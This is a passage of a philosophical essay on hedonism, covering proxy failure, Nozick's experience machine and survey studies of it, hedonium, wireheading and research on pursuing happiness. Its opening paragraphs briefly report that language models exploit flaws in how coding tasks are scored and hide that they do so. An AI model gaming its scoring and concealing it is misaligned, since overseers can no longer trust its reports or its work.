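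AI researchers can use the same mathematics without begging the question, because they usually know that the reward they specify is a stand-in for what they want. Neth cites 2023 work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who trained AI systems on a simplified model of reward and found that true performance rose and then fell, much as value does in the happiness and beauty example. He also cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that language models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks, and obscure the fact that they are doing so. The researchers can call this failure because they wanted working programs, regardless of the score. Hedonists and their critics, by contrast, disagree about whether there is any aim beyond happiness.

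In *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), Heather Roff, a researcher on AI and ethics, argues that systems trained by reward reason like hedonistic utilitarians, with reward in the role of pleasure, and that familiar objections to utilitarianism reappear as problems in AI safety. The parallel is useful for thinking about maximisation, but it is imperfect in two ways. A utilitarian aims at everyone's happiness, so a system that maximises only its own reward is more like an egoist. Reward in these systems, as in Dubey and colleagues' simulations, also need not feel like anything. A system that games its reward is therefore weak evidence about whether people who pursue happiness are missing something.

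### Not being sure what matters

The theorem matters most to people who are undecided between hedonism and its rivals. Suppose a planner thinks there is some chance, p, that beauty is as valuable as happiness, and otherwise that it has no value. If he maximises expected value, he should choose the state with the highest

x + p × y

With Neth's limit on resources, the best choices are:

| Chance that beauty matters | Happiness | Beauty |
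|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 4.18 | 0.86 |
| 50 per cent | 3.74 | 2.74 |
| 100 per cent | 3.32 | 3.32 |

At 50 per cent, he gives up about half a unit of happiness and gets more than two and a half units of beauty. Even at 10 per cent, he keeps some beauty, because gaining the last bit of happiness would mean losing a lot of beauty. He should give up all the beauty only if the chance is below about 5 per cent.

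This is a good reason for an undecided person not to maximise happiness alone, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a unit of value on the hedonist's view is worth the same as a unit on the rival view. There is no agreed way to compare the two, and a hedonist might think that the happiness at stake matters far more than the rival view allows.

The other assumption is that each extra unit of happiness takes more resources to produce than the last. Suppose instead that every unit of happiness or beauty takes the same resources, however much there already is, and that the two can total at most 5 units. Moving a unit from happiness to beauty then loses 1 unit of expected value and gains only p, the probability that beauty matters. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that beauty matters should still put everything into happiness.

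It isn't obvious which kind of limit is realistic. Within one life, happiness probably does get harder to increase, especially if there is a ceiling on how good a person can feel. But a hedonic utilitarian adds up happiness across people, and making a second person happy may be no harder than making the first happy. The same could be true of friendship and knowledge, which also increase with the number of people who have them. An undecided person should therefore be more confident in the case for balance when planning her own life than when comparing whole populations.

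### Goods that make people happy

In Neth's example, happiness and beauty compete for resources. Friendship doesn't usually compete with happiness, because friends are a main source of happiness. This undermines the theorem's proof, which assumes that reducing an omitted feature while keeping everything else the same always frees resources.

Suppose Maria has ten free hours a week and divides them between seeing friends and watching television. Her happiness is

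2√f + √t

where f is the number of hours with friends and t the number of hours of television. If she cares only about happiness, she will spend eight hours with friends and two watching television, which gives her about 7.1 units. Cutting her time with friends to five hours would not free anything. To stay as happy as before, she would need nearly seven hours of television, or almost twelve hours in all.

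Maximising Maria's proxy doesn't reduce friendship to its minimum, even though the proxy leaves friendship out. The guarantee of unlimited loss is also less certain to hold here. According to the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises AI safety research, one condition for that loss is that the resources needed to increase one feature, and the gain from increasing it, do not depend on the level of the others. This condition fails whenever friendship or knowledge makes happiness easier to achieve.

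Suppose someone invents a form of entertainment four times as enjoyable as television, so that the second term becomes 4√t. Maria's best plan is now two hours with friends and eight with the new entertainment. Her happiness doubles to about 14.1. But if each hour with friends is also worth 2 units in itself, her wellbeing falls from about 23 to about 18. A hedonist would say she is twice as well off as before, because he thinks time with friends has no value beyond the happiness it brings.

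This is closer to how John and colleagues describe proxy failure than to the theorem. They distinguish actions that produce both the proxy and the goal from actions that produce only the proxy. Rewarding the proxy encourages both kinds, and the second kind is often easier. As long as the easiest way to be happy is to see friends, someone who pursues happiness will tend to have friends. The danger grows as people find easier ways to be happy that don't involve anyone else.

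The biology of pleasure and the history of human happiness may be poor guides to the effects of maximising happiness. Even if friendship matters in itself, pursuing happiness could have been harmless for most people in the past because they had few ways to be happy without friends. A critic can therefore accept that happy people usually have good lives and still object to maximising happiness with better technology.

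### Stopping before the loss

One way to avoid the loss is to forbid any change to the omitted features. In Neth's example, a planner at (3, 3) who had to keep beauty at 3 could raise happiness to 3.58, and the total value of 6.58 would be close to the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted features stay fixed, a suitably chosen proxy can rise only if true utility rises too. They admit this would be difficult for a large and unknown set of features. Keeping features fixed can also be undesirable. One of the NeurIPS referees imagined a growing tree whose height was not in the proxy, so the machine had to keep cutting it back.

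Another remedy is to change the proxy along the way. Suppose the planner has reached 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. A small amount of resources now produces four times as much beauty as happiness, so he should start pursuing beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources. They prove that, under Compactness and some further conditions, a planner will approach the best possible state if he keeps shifting resources from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive one while holding the others fixed.

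Neth objects that this requires the planner to measure every feature and to know how much each adds to true utility. People use proxies because they can't do that. Making one's preferences consistent isn't enough either, though some decision theorists might say it is all a person has to do. A planner who cares only about happiness has perfectly consistent preferences, and so might an AI system whose goal is to kill everyone.

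Neth prefers what he calls chill optimisation. The planner pursues the best proxy he can find, stops as soon as things seem to be getting worse, and then looks for a better one. The planner only has to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it. In the example, he would stop at about 6.58, when he first had to give up beauty for happiness. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other proposals for limiting how hard AI systems pursue goals that their designers may have specified badly.

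Neth accepts that it can be hard to tell when things are getting worse. The damage may appear years later, and a natural disaster or somebody else's actions may have caused it. A planner could then carry on with a harmful policy or abandon a good one.

This approach is especially difficult with happiness, because people's feelings are often the first sign that something has gone wrong. Officials in Hanoi could see the problem because there were rats without tails. Someone who is losing her friends usually notices because she feels lonely, and she may then do something about it. If a drug or very good entertainment prevents the loneliness, she may not notice the loss, and she will tell the planner that things are going well. A planner who suspects that friendship matters in itself would have to check whether people still have friends, even if they are content.

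## The experience machine and a universe filled with bliss

On a hedonist's view, someone who loses her friends without noticing is no worse off, as long as she feels just as good. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described an extreme case. A person floats in a tank while a machine stimulates his brain to give him whatever experiences he chose beforehand from a large library. Once inside, he believes he is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs him outside. Nozick asked whether we would plug in, and expected us to refuse.

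In Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, people come out every two years to choose their next experiences. In his 1989 version, the choice is for life, trustworthy beings from another galaxy run the machines, and people forget having entered. He wanted to remove every reason for refusing except that a life might lack something even though it feels wonderful. The rats that pressed levers for brain stimulation may have wanted it more than they enjoyed it, but Nozick stipulates that people in his machine enjoy themselves.

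### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

The argument against hedonism has three premises:

1. If wellbeing consists only in the balance of happiness over suffering, life in the machine would be at least as good for a person as any real life.
2. Most people judge that it would not be.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that something besides happiness is good for people.

If all three are true, hedonism is probably false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that a stricter version of the argument, which infers what is valuable directly from what most people value, would be invalid. For example, most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't necessarily mistaken.

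Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. They may also want contact with a deeper reality than any that people could construct.

Nozick then imagined machines that would meet some of these wishes. A transformation machine would make people as brave or kind as they liked, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever they would have achieved. He thought people would still object, because the machines would be living their lives for them. The result machine helps separate wanting a disease cured from wanting to cure it. A doctor who refuses the original machine may be thinking mostly of her patients. If the result machine would cure them all,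 her only reason to refuse would be the value of doing the work herself, and it is less obvious that she would still refuse.

In 1989 Nozick added an example about a parent's hopes for a child. Few parents would want their daughter to have a happy life in which critics only pretend to admire her paintings, her husband is secretly unfaithful and her children detest her, even if she never found out. Nozick insisted that contact with reality is important whether or not people desire it. This puts him closer to objective list theorists than to desire theorists, since a simple desire theory implies that the few people who want to enter the machine would be better off inside it.

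Refusing to enter doesn't by itself conflict with hedonic utilitarianism. A utilitarian might stay outside the machine to persuade two other people to enter, because two blissful lives contain more happiness than one. Other people refuse because they have children to look after or because a girlfriend would be sad. Nozick told his readers to set such duties aside, but survey respondents mention them anyway. Premise 2 depends on a judgement about what is good for the person in the machine, and asking people whether they would plug in is a poor way to get that judgement.

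### What people choose

Researchers have since surveyed people about versions of this choice. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked American undergraduates to imagine they were already in the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, compared Nozick's story with several new ones in a survey of first-year marketing and philosophy students. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, surveyed American adults online.

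| Choice | Participants | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's 1974 machine (Weijers 2013) | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, or return to a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or return to life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Choose for a stranger who has spent half his life in the machine and was happier there (Weijers 2013) | About 80 | 55% |
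| Enter a machine that makes life much more enjoyable (Weijers 2018) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, when all one's family and friends have entered their own machines (Weijers 2018) | 101 | 68% |
| Choose for a stranger who will be equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

Most people refused Nozick's machine, as he expected, but many gave reasons that his thought experiment was meant to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who preferred reality showed imaginative resistance, for example by worrying that the machine might break down or fail to make them happy. Another 9 per cent said roughly that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonistic reason to refuse.

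Weijers also discounted the answers of students who called the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair, since one of Nozick's own objections was that life in the machine is artificial.

### Attachment to the life one has

De Brigard wanted to know whether people refuse the machine because they value reality or because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In his story, which *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, someone tells you that you were connected to the machine by mistake in place of another person. You can go back to your real life, or stay and have your memory of the conversation removed. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, they should now choose to leave.

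Of the 24 students offered a real life in prison, only 3 (13 per cent) chose it. Anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, so this figure does not show how people respond to the reversed choice in general, though accounts of the experiment often present it as if it did. The Monaco version is more revealing because the artist's life is both real and presumably very enjoyable, which gives someone who values reality and someone who values pleasure reason to choose it. Half the students still stayed in the machine. In a third version, which said only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, 59 per cent stayed.

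With 24 people in a group, one student's answer changes the result by about four percentage points. De Brigard also didn't give the same students Nozick's original story, so their answers can be compared only roughly with other people's answers to it. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk. Someone who has never seen the world outside the machine could reasonably worry about what it is like, regardless of whether reality is valuable.

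Another problem, which Basil Smith pointed out in 2011, is that a student who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, even if they were never real, and has to start again among strangers. Staying for that reason would not be irrational. In 2018, Weijers tested how much relationships matter by telling participants that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own. The share who would enter rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Participants could no longer see these people whether or not they entered, but inside the machine they would seem to be with improved versions of them.

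Much of reality's appeal therefore seems to be that people's loved ones are there. This is awkward for anyone who thinks contact with reality is valuable whatever it contains, but less so for an objective list theorist who thinks friendship is good in itself, because staying outside the machine no longer preserves the friendships. The figures also fit a hedonist explanation, which is that the participants were imagining how much they would miss their friends.

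Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week and people interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine. He tested many possible influences without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance. If the link with depression is real, it fits Nozick's warning that the question is whether life in the machine would be the best life, not whether it would be better than a miserable one.

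### Choosing for Boris

De Brigard's reversal replaces the bias in favour of reality with a bias in favour of the machine. Weijers tried to remove both. In his scenario, a stranger named Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say which was best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else and assuming that the machine would work perfectly.

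A small majority chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. Weijers later divided this difference into three parts. Rewriting the story to remove distractions added about 16 points, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself added about 12. Giving the stranger an equal history in both worlds added another 12. Only the last change removes the status quo from the story, although asking about a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to it. So status quo bias probably explains between 30 and 60 per cent of the shift.

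When two other philosophers, Hindriks and Douven, replaced the machine with a pill in 2018, the share of participants who chose the more pleasant option rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is more familiar than a tank, but it also changes what people have to give up. Someone who takes it still lives in the real world and sees her real friends, and only her feelings no longer depend on how things are going. The result is therefore little evidence about whether people value reality.

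The study bears on the signal view. Yudkowsky said he would never take a pill that gave him the joy of discovery without a discovery, but about half the participants accepted a pill that made them feel better than their circumstances warranted. People seem to mind losing contact with the world more than having pleasant feelings that don't match it.

Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence against the idea that philosophers give more reliable answers than students. Philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others failed to imagine the case as described. Philosophers may also be biased by having read for decades that one should refuse the machine.

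### What survives the experiments

Weijers concluded that his relatively unbiased version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. Rowland thinks Weijers missed that a person could choose the machine for Boris and still think reality is good in itself. Life in the machine is far more enjoyable than life outside, and she might think that so much extra pleasure matters more. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

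Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and the machine could not malfunction. Of 81 participants, 73 said he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that life in the machine would be safer or more pleasant. If only happiness mattered to the participants, they should have been indifferent between the two lives.

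The survey did not let participants say they were indifferent, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious flaw. Rowland replies that participants also had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

A better objection is that, in this version, choosing reality doesn't mean giving up any happiness. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent sure that only happiness is good for people. She should still choose reality for Boris, because it has a 1 per cent chance of making his life better and no chance of making it less happy. Somebody who values reality above almost everything would make the same choice. This explains why a near-hedonist might choose reality, but not why most participants wrote that reality matters in itself.

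De Lazari-Radek and Singer raise another doubt about such comparisons. Someone who really makes scientific discoveries helps other people in a way that someone who only seems to make them doesn't. We may think the first life is better because it does more good, and then mistake this for a judgement about which life is better for the person living it. Rowland told participants to ignore effects on others, but it isn't clear that people can do this.

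The experiments are best read as showing that most people give reality some weight, though many would give it up for enough pleasure. Hedonism is incompatible with giving reality even a little weight, so the results still count against it. But they count against it much less than Nozick's readers supposed, because attachment to the familiar, duties to others and caution could all produce part of the preference. A survey would be more informative if the machine life it offered Boris were only slightly happier. If most people turned down 5 per cent more happiness for him, they could not be valuing reality only as a tie-breaker between equally happy lives.

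### From a machine for people to hedonium

Nozick's machine simulates a full life, with projects, setbacks and friends. Someone who wanted only to maximise pleasure would have no reason to include these unless they made the experience more pleasant. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus to imagine a life of perfect pleasure with the mind of an oyster, which couldn't remember its pleasures or look forward to them. Protarchus gives up his defence of pleasure. Modern hedonists answer that pleasure has to be conscious to count, but by their standard an oyster conscious only of bliss would still be extremely well off.

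In 2021 the philosopher K. Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine. The machine produces a constant high like that of heroin, but no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent said that this was a good future we should desire to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting, although neither feeling would exist inside it. It also suggests that asking about everyone at once invites a moral judgement, when hedonism is only a theory of what is good for each individual. This second criticism is fair if the target is hedonism, but hedonic utilitarians do make moral judgements about whole worlds, so the question is appropriate for testing their view.

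Hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, takes the idea further. If it could be made, a hedonic utilitarian would seem to want as much of the universe as possible turned into it. People who hope for a large and happy future usually imagine enormous numbers of people, perhaps living in computer simulations, who fall in love, learn things and make art. But hedonic utilitarianism counts only happiness and suffering, so it doesn't require any of this.

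Today, everything that feels pleasure is a living creature with a past and a future. Adding pleasure to the world therefore requires improving lives or creating new ones, so pleasure is a reasonable proxy for happy lives. This would change if engineers could produce experiences without lives. Suppose that a computer can simulate human experience, that every minute takes the same amount of computation, and that a simulated woman's pleasure averages +2 over her life and reaches +10 in her best minute. Repeating that minute would produce five times as much pleasure as simulating her whole life, for the same computation. The repeated minute might be the one in which she learns that her child is safe, though she would never have met the child and would never get to take him home.

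Letting simulated people know one another would also take a lot of computation. If 100 people all know one another, and each needs a mental model of every other, the computer has to maintain 9,900 such models, whereas 100 solitary minds need none. A designer might find that the most efficient source of intense pleasure is a still simpler mind, more like a bee at a flower than a human being. We would expect this from the theorem on omitted features, because memories, plans and friends use resources and a hedonist gives them no value of their own.

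Nobody knows whether a computer could feel anything or what resources a minute of bliss would require. The example shows only that hedonic utilitarianism does not by itself guarantee that the best future by its standard would contain people.

### The GDP test

A hedonist might say the worry is unrealistic. Perhaps only conscious beings can feel pleasure, and perhaps consciousness requires a sense of oneself as lasting through time, with beliefs and plans. If so, bliss would require something like a life, and the most pleasant future would contain happy lives.

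Critics answer with an analogy to an economist who says that a country's gross domestic product is what ultimately matters, because people in richer countries are generally better off. A colleague describes a country whose GDP is rising only because pollution makes people ill and they spend more on medicine. The economist could reply that this rarely happens. But if he admits that he would not want GDP to rise in such a country, then he ultimately valued people's welfare and used GDP only as a proxy for it, even if the two usually rise together.

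The same test applies to pleasure. Suppose a hedonist would be dismayed if the best way to maximise pleasure turned out to be a universe of repeated moments without lives. Her dismay shows that she values something about happy lives besides their pleasure, even if the facts will probably turn out otherwise. The test doesn't require hedonium to be possible in practice, because she only has to be able to imagine it and be disposed to reject it.

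This is a good way to find out what someone values, but it has the same limit as Nozick's argument. The economist learns that he doesn't ultimately care about GDP, but he has to trust his reaction to the case to conclude that GDP doesn't ultimately matter. A hedonist who distrusts her reaction to hedonium can accept it as evidence about her psychology but not about value.

The test also creates a problem for people who use it. If they say that happy lives are what matters, we can apply the test to a universe that contains the same happy life a trillion times, identical in every detail. Many people would find this disappointing too, and would want variety or a history that develops over time. By the test's standard, they never valued happy lives as such. They may have valued many things that occur together in the lives they know, which is roughly what objective list theorists claim.

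One compromise is to count pleasure only when it is part of something like a life. This rules out the repeated minute, but a hedonist then has to explain why the surrounding life matters. The obvious reasons, such as having plans or caring about other people, seem to be goods in their own right. The compromise might also exclude simple animals. If a fish has no plans and little memory, its pleasures would not count, and perhaps its pains would not either.

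### Bliss without a life

The most direct reply is to accept the conclusion. If only pleasure is good in itself, a universe full of it is better than one with less, and our attachment to human lives is like preferring money to what it buys. This is consistent, but hedonic utilitarians often make their view attractive by describing worlds in which everyone flourishes. Someone who accepts hedonium can't rely on the appeal of those worlds, because on her view they may waste most of their resources.

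A hedonist can defend the value of repeated bliss by comparing it with suffering. If a computer repeated one minute of agony in a mind with no past, plans or friends, almost everyone would want to switch it off, even though the pain didn't belong to a life. If repeated agony is terrible wherever it occurs, it is natural to think that repeated bliss is good wherever it occurs. This seems to me the best argument hedonists have here, since it relies on a reaction their critics share.

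Critics could answer that bliss need not be as good as agony is bad. Gloor's tranquilism implies that the agony is bad and that the bliss is no better than nothing. A less extreme critic could say that the bliss has some value but much less than the same pleasure would have in a good life. The example refutes the claim that feelings matter only as part of a life, but it doesn't show that the best use of the universe would be to fill it with isolated feelings.

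Our intuitions about hedonium may also be unreliable. We picture it from outside, as grey and silent matter, and overlook the pleasure it feels. A mind that can't remember the previous minute can't get bored, though we may imagine that the repetition would become tedious. Humans had no occasion to develop sensible reactions to such minds or to the astronomical numbers involved. The surveys on the experience machine give this reply some support, because even philosophers often failed to imagine that simpler case correctly.

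But if our intuitions about a universe of repeated bliss are unreliable, they can't show that it would be wonderful any more than that it would be terrible. A hedonist then has to rely on a general argument, such as Sinhababu's argument from introspection, and we learn little from introspecting on human pleasures about how to compare them with a hundred billion repeated minutes. The objection also doesn't depend on large numbers, since people can be uneasy about replacing a single happy life with a single repeated minute.

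### Whether great pleasure needs a rich mind

Some hedonists expect the most pleasant possible future to look quite different from the hedonium in these examples. They think the best experiences are rich ones, such as understanding something profound or loving someone deeply, and that larger minds could have experiences far better than ours. On this view, the best future might contain connected and growing minds.

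Whether they are right depends partly on how pleasure increases with the size of a mind. Suppose 100 units of computation are available, and a mind using one unit can feel one unit of pleasure.

| How pleasure grows with computation | One mind using all 100 units | 100 minds using one unit each |
|---|---|---|
| With the square of computation | 10,000 | 100 |
| In proportion to computation | 100 | 100 |
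| With the square root of computation | 10 | 100 |

In the first case, a hedonic utilitarian should build one vast mind, and in the last she should build many tiny ones. Nobody has evidence about which case is closer to the truth. Even in the first case, the vast mind might not have a good life as most people understand it, because it might have the most pleasure if it contemplated one magnificent thought forever, without companions.

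The reply also depends on bliss requiring love and understanding, so the GDP test applies to it. A hedonist who hopes that bliss will require them should ask whether she would still want them if it didn't. If she would, she values them for their own sake.

### Designing bliss for people who go on living

A more modest defence concerns people rather than matter in general. Wireheading means altering a mind's reward system so that it is happy all the time. *Wireheading Done Right* suggests that people dismiss the idea too quickly, perhaps because opposing hedonism makes them look intellectually sophisticated. It argues that present methods are crude, and that better ones might let people be happy without ruining their lives.

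The essay distinguishes three kinds of euphoria. Fast euphoria is the excitement that comes from stimulants, exercise or looking forward to something. Slow euphoria comes from opioids, a massage or a hug. Spiritual euphoria depends on how a person sees the world as a whole, and people seek it through meditation, philosophy or psychedelic drugs. When a person takes a drug for fast or slow euphoria, her body reacts so that the same dose has less effect each time, and she feels the opposite of what she wanted when the drug wears off. She ends up anxious after too much of a calming drug and low after too much of a stimulant.

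Preventing these reactions would not be enough, because fast euphoria also reinforces whatever someone is doing while she feels it. People on methamphetamine can spend tens of hours on one repetitive task, such as a game, and lose interest in everything else. The euphoria also draws their attention to the present so strongly that they stop caring about their own futures. While on the drug, a woman who normally saves for retirement may be unable to think of the person who will retire as herself. The essay proposes combining psychological, chemical, electrical and genetic methods in a balanced way, alongside a systematic exploration of different states of consciousness.

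These warnings are good reasons for a person not to seek happiness through crude stimulation. A hedonist can accept all of them, since addicts and people who neglect their health often end up suffering. Well-designed bliss would also avoid much of what worries people about the experience machine, because those who had it could still have real friends and do real work. The participants who refused the machine but accepted a pill seem to have drawn this distinction.

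It doesn't answer the argument about hedonium, however. The essay argues for preserving curiosity and foresight largely because people need them to keep functioning. Hedonium maintained by machines wouldn't need them, so a hedonist would have no further reason to preserve these abilities unless they made the bliss greater. Someone who wants future people to keep them anyway values something besides pleasure.

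### Deciding without knowing what matters

A hedonic utilitarian who became able to create hedonium could still be unsure that her theory was true. Suppose that each unit of resources would produce either hedonium worth 1,000 if hedonism is true and nothing if it is false, or happy lives worth 10 in both cases. If *p* is the probability that hedonism is true, the expected values are

hedonium: 1,000 × *p*

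happy lives: 10

Hedonium has the higher expected value whenever *p*, the probability that hedonism is true, is above 1 per cent. Someone who was 95 per cent sure that hedonism was false should still fill the universe with hedonium, because its expected value would be 1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

As with happiness and beauty, the result depends on how the two theories' units compare, and there is no agreed way to compare them. Suppose that happy lives are worth 10 per unit if hedonism is true but 10,000 if it is false. The expected value of happy lives becomes

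10 × *p* + 10,000 × (1 − *p*)

and hedonium is better only if *p* is above about 91 per cent. A person could therefore make the calculation recommend almost anything by choosing a scale, which is a good reason not to act on it alone when the decision is permanent.

She could divide the universe instead. If half the resources went to hedonium and half to happy lives, she would achieve about half of what each theory recommends, and she would not lose everything if one theory were wrong. Dividing resources makes more sense for a universe than for one person, because spending half her life in the experience machine would interrupt her real life. Those who think hedonium is worthless would still regard half the universe as wasted, but hedonists would think the same about much of the other half. Many hedonic utilitarians might also accept this compromise because they need other people's cooperation,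 or because they think it is wrong to impose a future that nearly everyone else would reject.

A civilisation would lose comparatively little by waiting. If it could last a billion years, spending a thousand of them on the question would use one millionth of its time, and it could learn more about what pleasure is and whether simple minds can have it. A civilisation of happy people could still decide later to create hedonium, but a universe that had already become hedonium would contain nobody who could notice or regret a mistake.

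These reasons for caution make hedonic utilitarians less likely to act on the view's strangest conclusion, but they don't make the conclusion more plausible. A hedonic utilitarian who holds back only because she might be wrong still thinks that, if she were certain, she ought to replace every happy life with whatever produced more pleasure.

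## What happens when people and governments aim at happiness

People try to be happy, and some governments try to measure and raise their citizens' happiness. These attempts can fail in three ways. People may report feeling better when they don't, they may try to become happier and not succeed, or they may feel better but lose something else that was good for them. Only the third kind of failure counts against hedonism, because it would mean that happiness was the wrong goal.

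### Mill's crisis and the paradox of hedonism

Mill first read Bentham in the winter of 1821 and decided to reform the world. He relied on this project for his own happiness, since he could always make progress on it but never finish it. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20 and in low spirits, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He writes in his *Autobiography* that the answer was plainly no, and that he seemed to have nothing left to live for. He kept working mechanically for months. His mood began to lift when he wept over a passage in a French memoir in which a boy resolves to take his dead father's place in the family.

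Mill concluded that people become happy only if they aim at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art they pursue for its own sake. "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so," he wrote. He thought this indirect approach was best for people with a moderate capacity for enjoyment, which he took to be most people. But he never stopped believing that happiness is the purpose of life and the test of all rules of conduct.

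His own story fits this theory rather badly. Before the crisis, he was already focused on improving mankind, one of the aims he later recommended. At the time, he attributed the crisis to his education, which had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with good causes, and to his habit of analysis, which had worn that association away. By that account, trying too hard to be happy was not the cause.

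Sidgwick described the problem more carefully and called it the fundamental paradox of hedonism: "the impulse towards pleasure, if too predominant, defeats its own aim." He thought it scarcely affects passive pleasures of the senses, since a glutton can think constantly about the pleasure of eating without losing his appetite, but that it does affect active pleasures such as playing a game. Before a game starts, most players don't care about winning and only want the excitement of a contest. To get that excitement they have to start wanting to win, and a player who keeps his mind on his own enjoyment never quite does. Sidgwick thought the same was true of scholars and artists, and that people get the pleasures of kindness only if they want others to do well for those others' sake.

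The paradox of hedonism is different from proxy failure. In Hanoi, the number of rat tails went up while the rat problem got worse, whereas in the paradox happiness itself fails to go up. This gives us no reason to think that happiness is a stand-in for something else. Similarly, people who try hard to fall asleep often stay awake, but that doesn't show that sleep is unimportant.

### Experiments on wanting to be happy

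Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, proposed that seeking happiness can make people less happy because they become disappointed with how happy they feel. A student with high standards can be disappointed by a grade and still get good grades, but being disappointed with your happiness makes you less happy. Mauss and colleagues expected this to happen mainly when things are going well, such as when someone feels flat at her own birthday party and has nothing to blame for it. Someone who feels low after a friend's accident can blame the accident.

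In their first study, 59 women from the Denver area rated statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me" on a scale from 1 to 7. They also reported their moods, their satisfaction with life and how much stress they had been under for the past 18 months. The table shows how each outcome varied with how much the women valued happiness. A figure of −0.75 means that women who valued happiness one standard deviation more scored, on average, three quarters of a standard deviation lower on that outcome.

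| Outcome | Under low stress | Under high stress |
|---|---|---|
| Positive mood relative to negative mood | −0.75 | 0.05 |
| Satisfaction with life | −0.60 | −0.03 |
| Psychological wellbeing | −0.76 | −0.09 |
| Symptoms of depression | 0.59 | −0.13 |

These differences are large under low stress and almost disappear under high stress. But unhappiness could have caused the women's answers about valuing happiness. One of the seven statements was "I would like to be happier than I generally am", which an unhappy woman has an obvious reason to agree with. Mauss and colleagues reply that this would not explain why the pattern appeared only under low stress. That is a fair point, though 59 people are too few to establish precisely how stress changes a correlation.

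Their second study was an experiment with 69 young women. Half read a fake newspaper article claiming that happier people are more successful, healthy and popular. The other half read a version that made the same claims about people who make more accurate judgements. Each woman then watched either a happy film clip, in which a figure skater wins a gold medal, or a sad one, in which a man loses his wife. Afterwards she rated her feelings. The researchers also asked her to rate how much she liked two abstract shapes, because people in a good mood tend to like such things more.

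Of the 35 women who saw the happy clip, those who had read about happiness felt worse than those who had read about judgement, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Ratings of the shapes showed a similar gap. Which article they had read made no clear difference to women who saw the sad clip. After the happy clip, the women who had read about happiness also reported more disappointment, averaging 3.1 against 1.7 on a nine-point scale, and this could statistically account for the gap in how the two groups rated their feelings.

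The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but it is small and covers only a two-minute film. The article also recommended happiness partly as a route to health and success, so a woman who failed to enjoy the film may have been worrying about her prospects. Mauss and colleagues measured mood by dividing positive feelings by negative ones, whereas a hedonic utilitarian subtracts the negative from the positive. If a woman's ratings went from 6 positive and 2 negative to 8 positive and 4 negative, her ratio would fall from 3 to 2 while her net happiness stayed at 4.

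### What later studies found

Larger surveys have found the same pattern, but weaker. Hansenne (2021), in *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, gave the Denver questionnaire to 683 people in French-speaking Belgium. Those who valued happiness more were slightly less happy (−0.14) and less satisfied with life (−0.15), and had more symptoms of depression (0.27). A coefficient of −0.14 means valuing happiness accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in reported happiness. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, a survey of Spanish women, linked valuing happiness to more negative feelings but found no overall effect on its other two measures of wellbeing.

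The pattern also varies between countries. Hansenne describes a study that correlated valuing happiness with a combined measure of wellbeing. The correlation was −0.26 in an American sample and too close to zero to be reliable in a German one. It was 0.31 in Russia and 0.25 in East Asia, so people there who valued happiness more tended to have higher wellbeing. The Russians and East Asians were also more likely to see pursuing happiness as something people do together. Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues (2024), in *How to be happy from east to west*, likewise connect higher wellbeing with pursuing happiness in sociable, feasible and flexible ways.

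Hansenne also asked the Belgian participants whether they planned their time around enjoyment, for example by structuring their days to maximise their happiness. People who did so were happier (0.35) and less depressed (−0.17). This fits poorly with Mill's view, since these people were aiming fairly directly at happiness. But the survey can't show that the planning made them happy. Hansenne points out that people who are already happy, or who have more freedom, may find it easier to fill their days with things they like.

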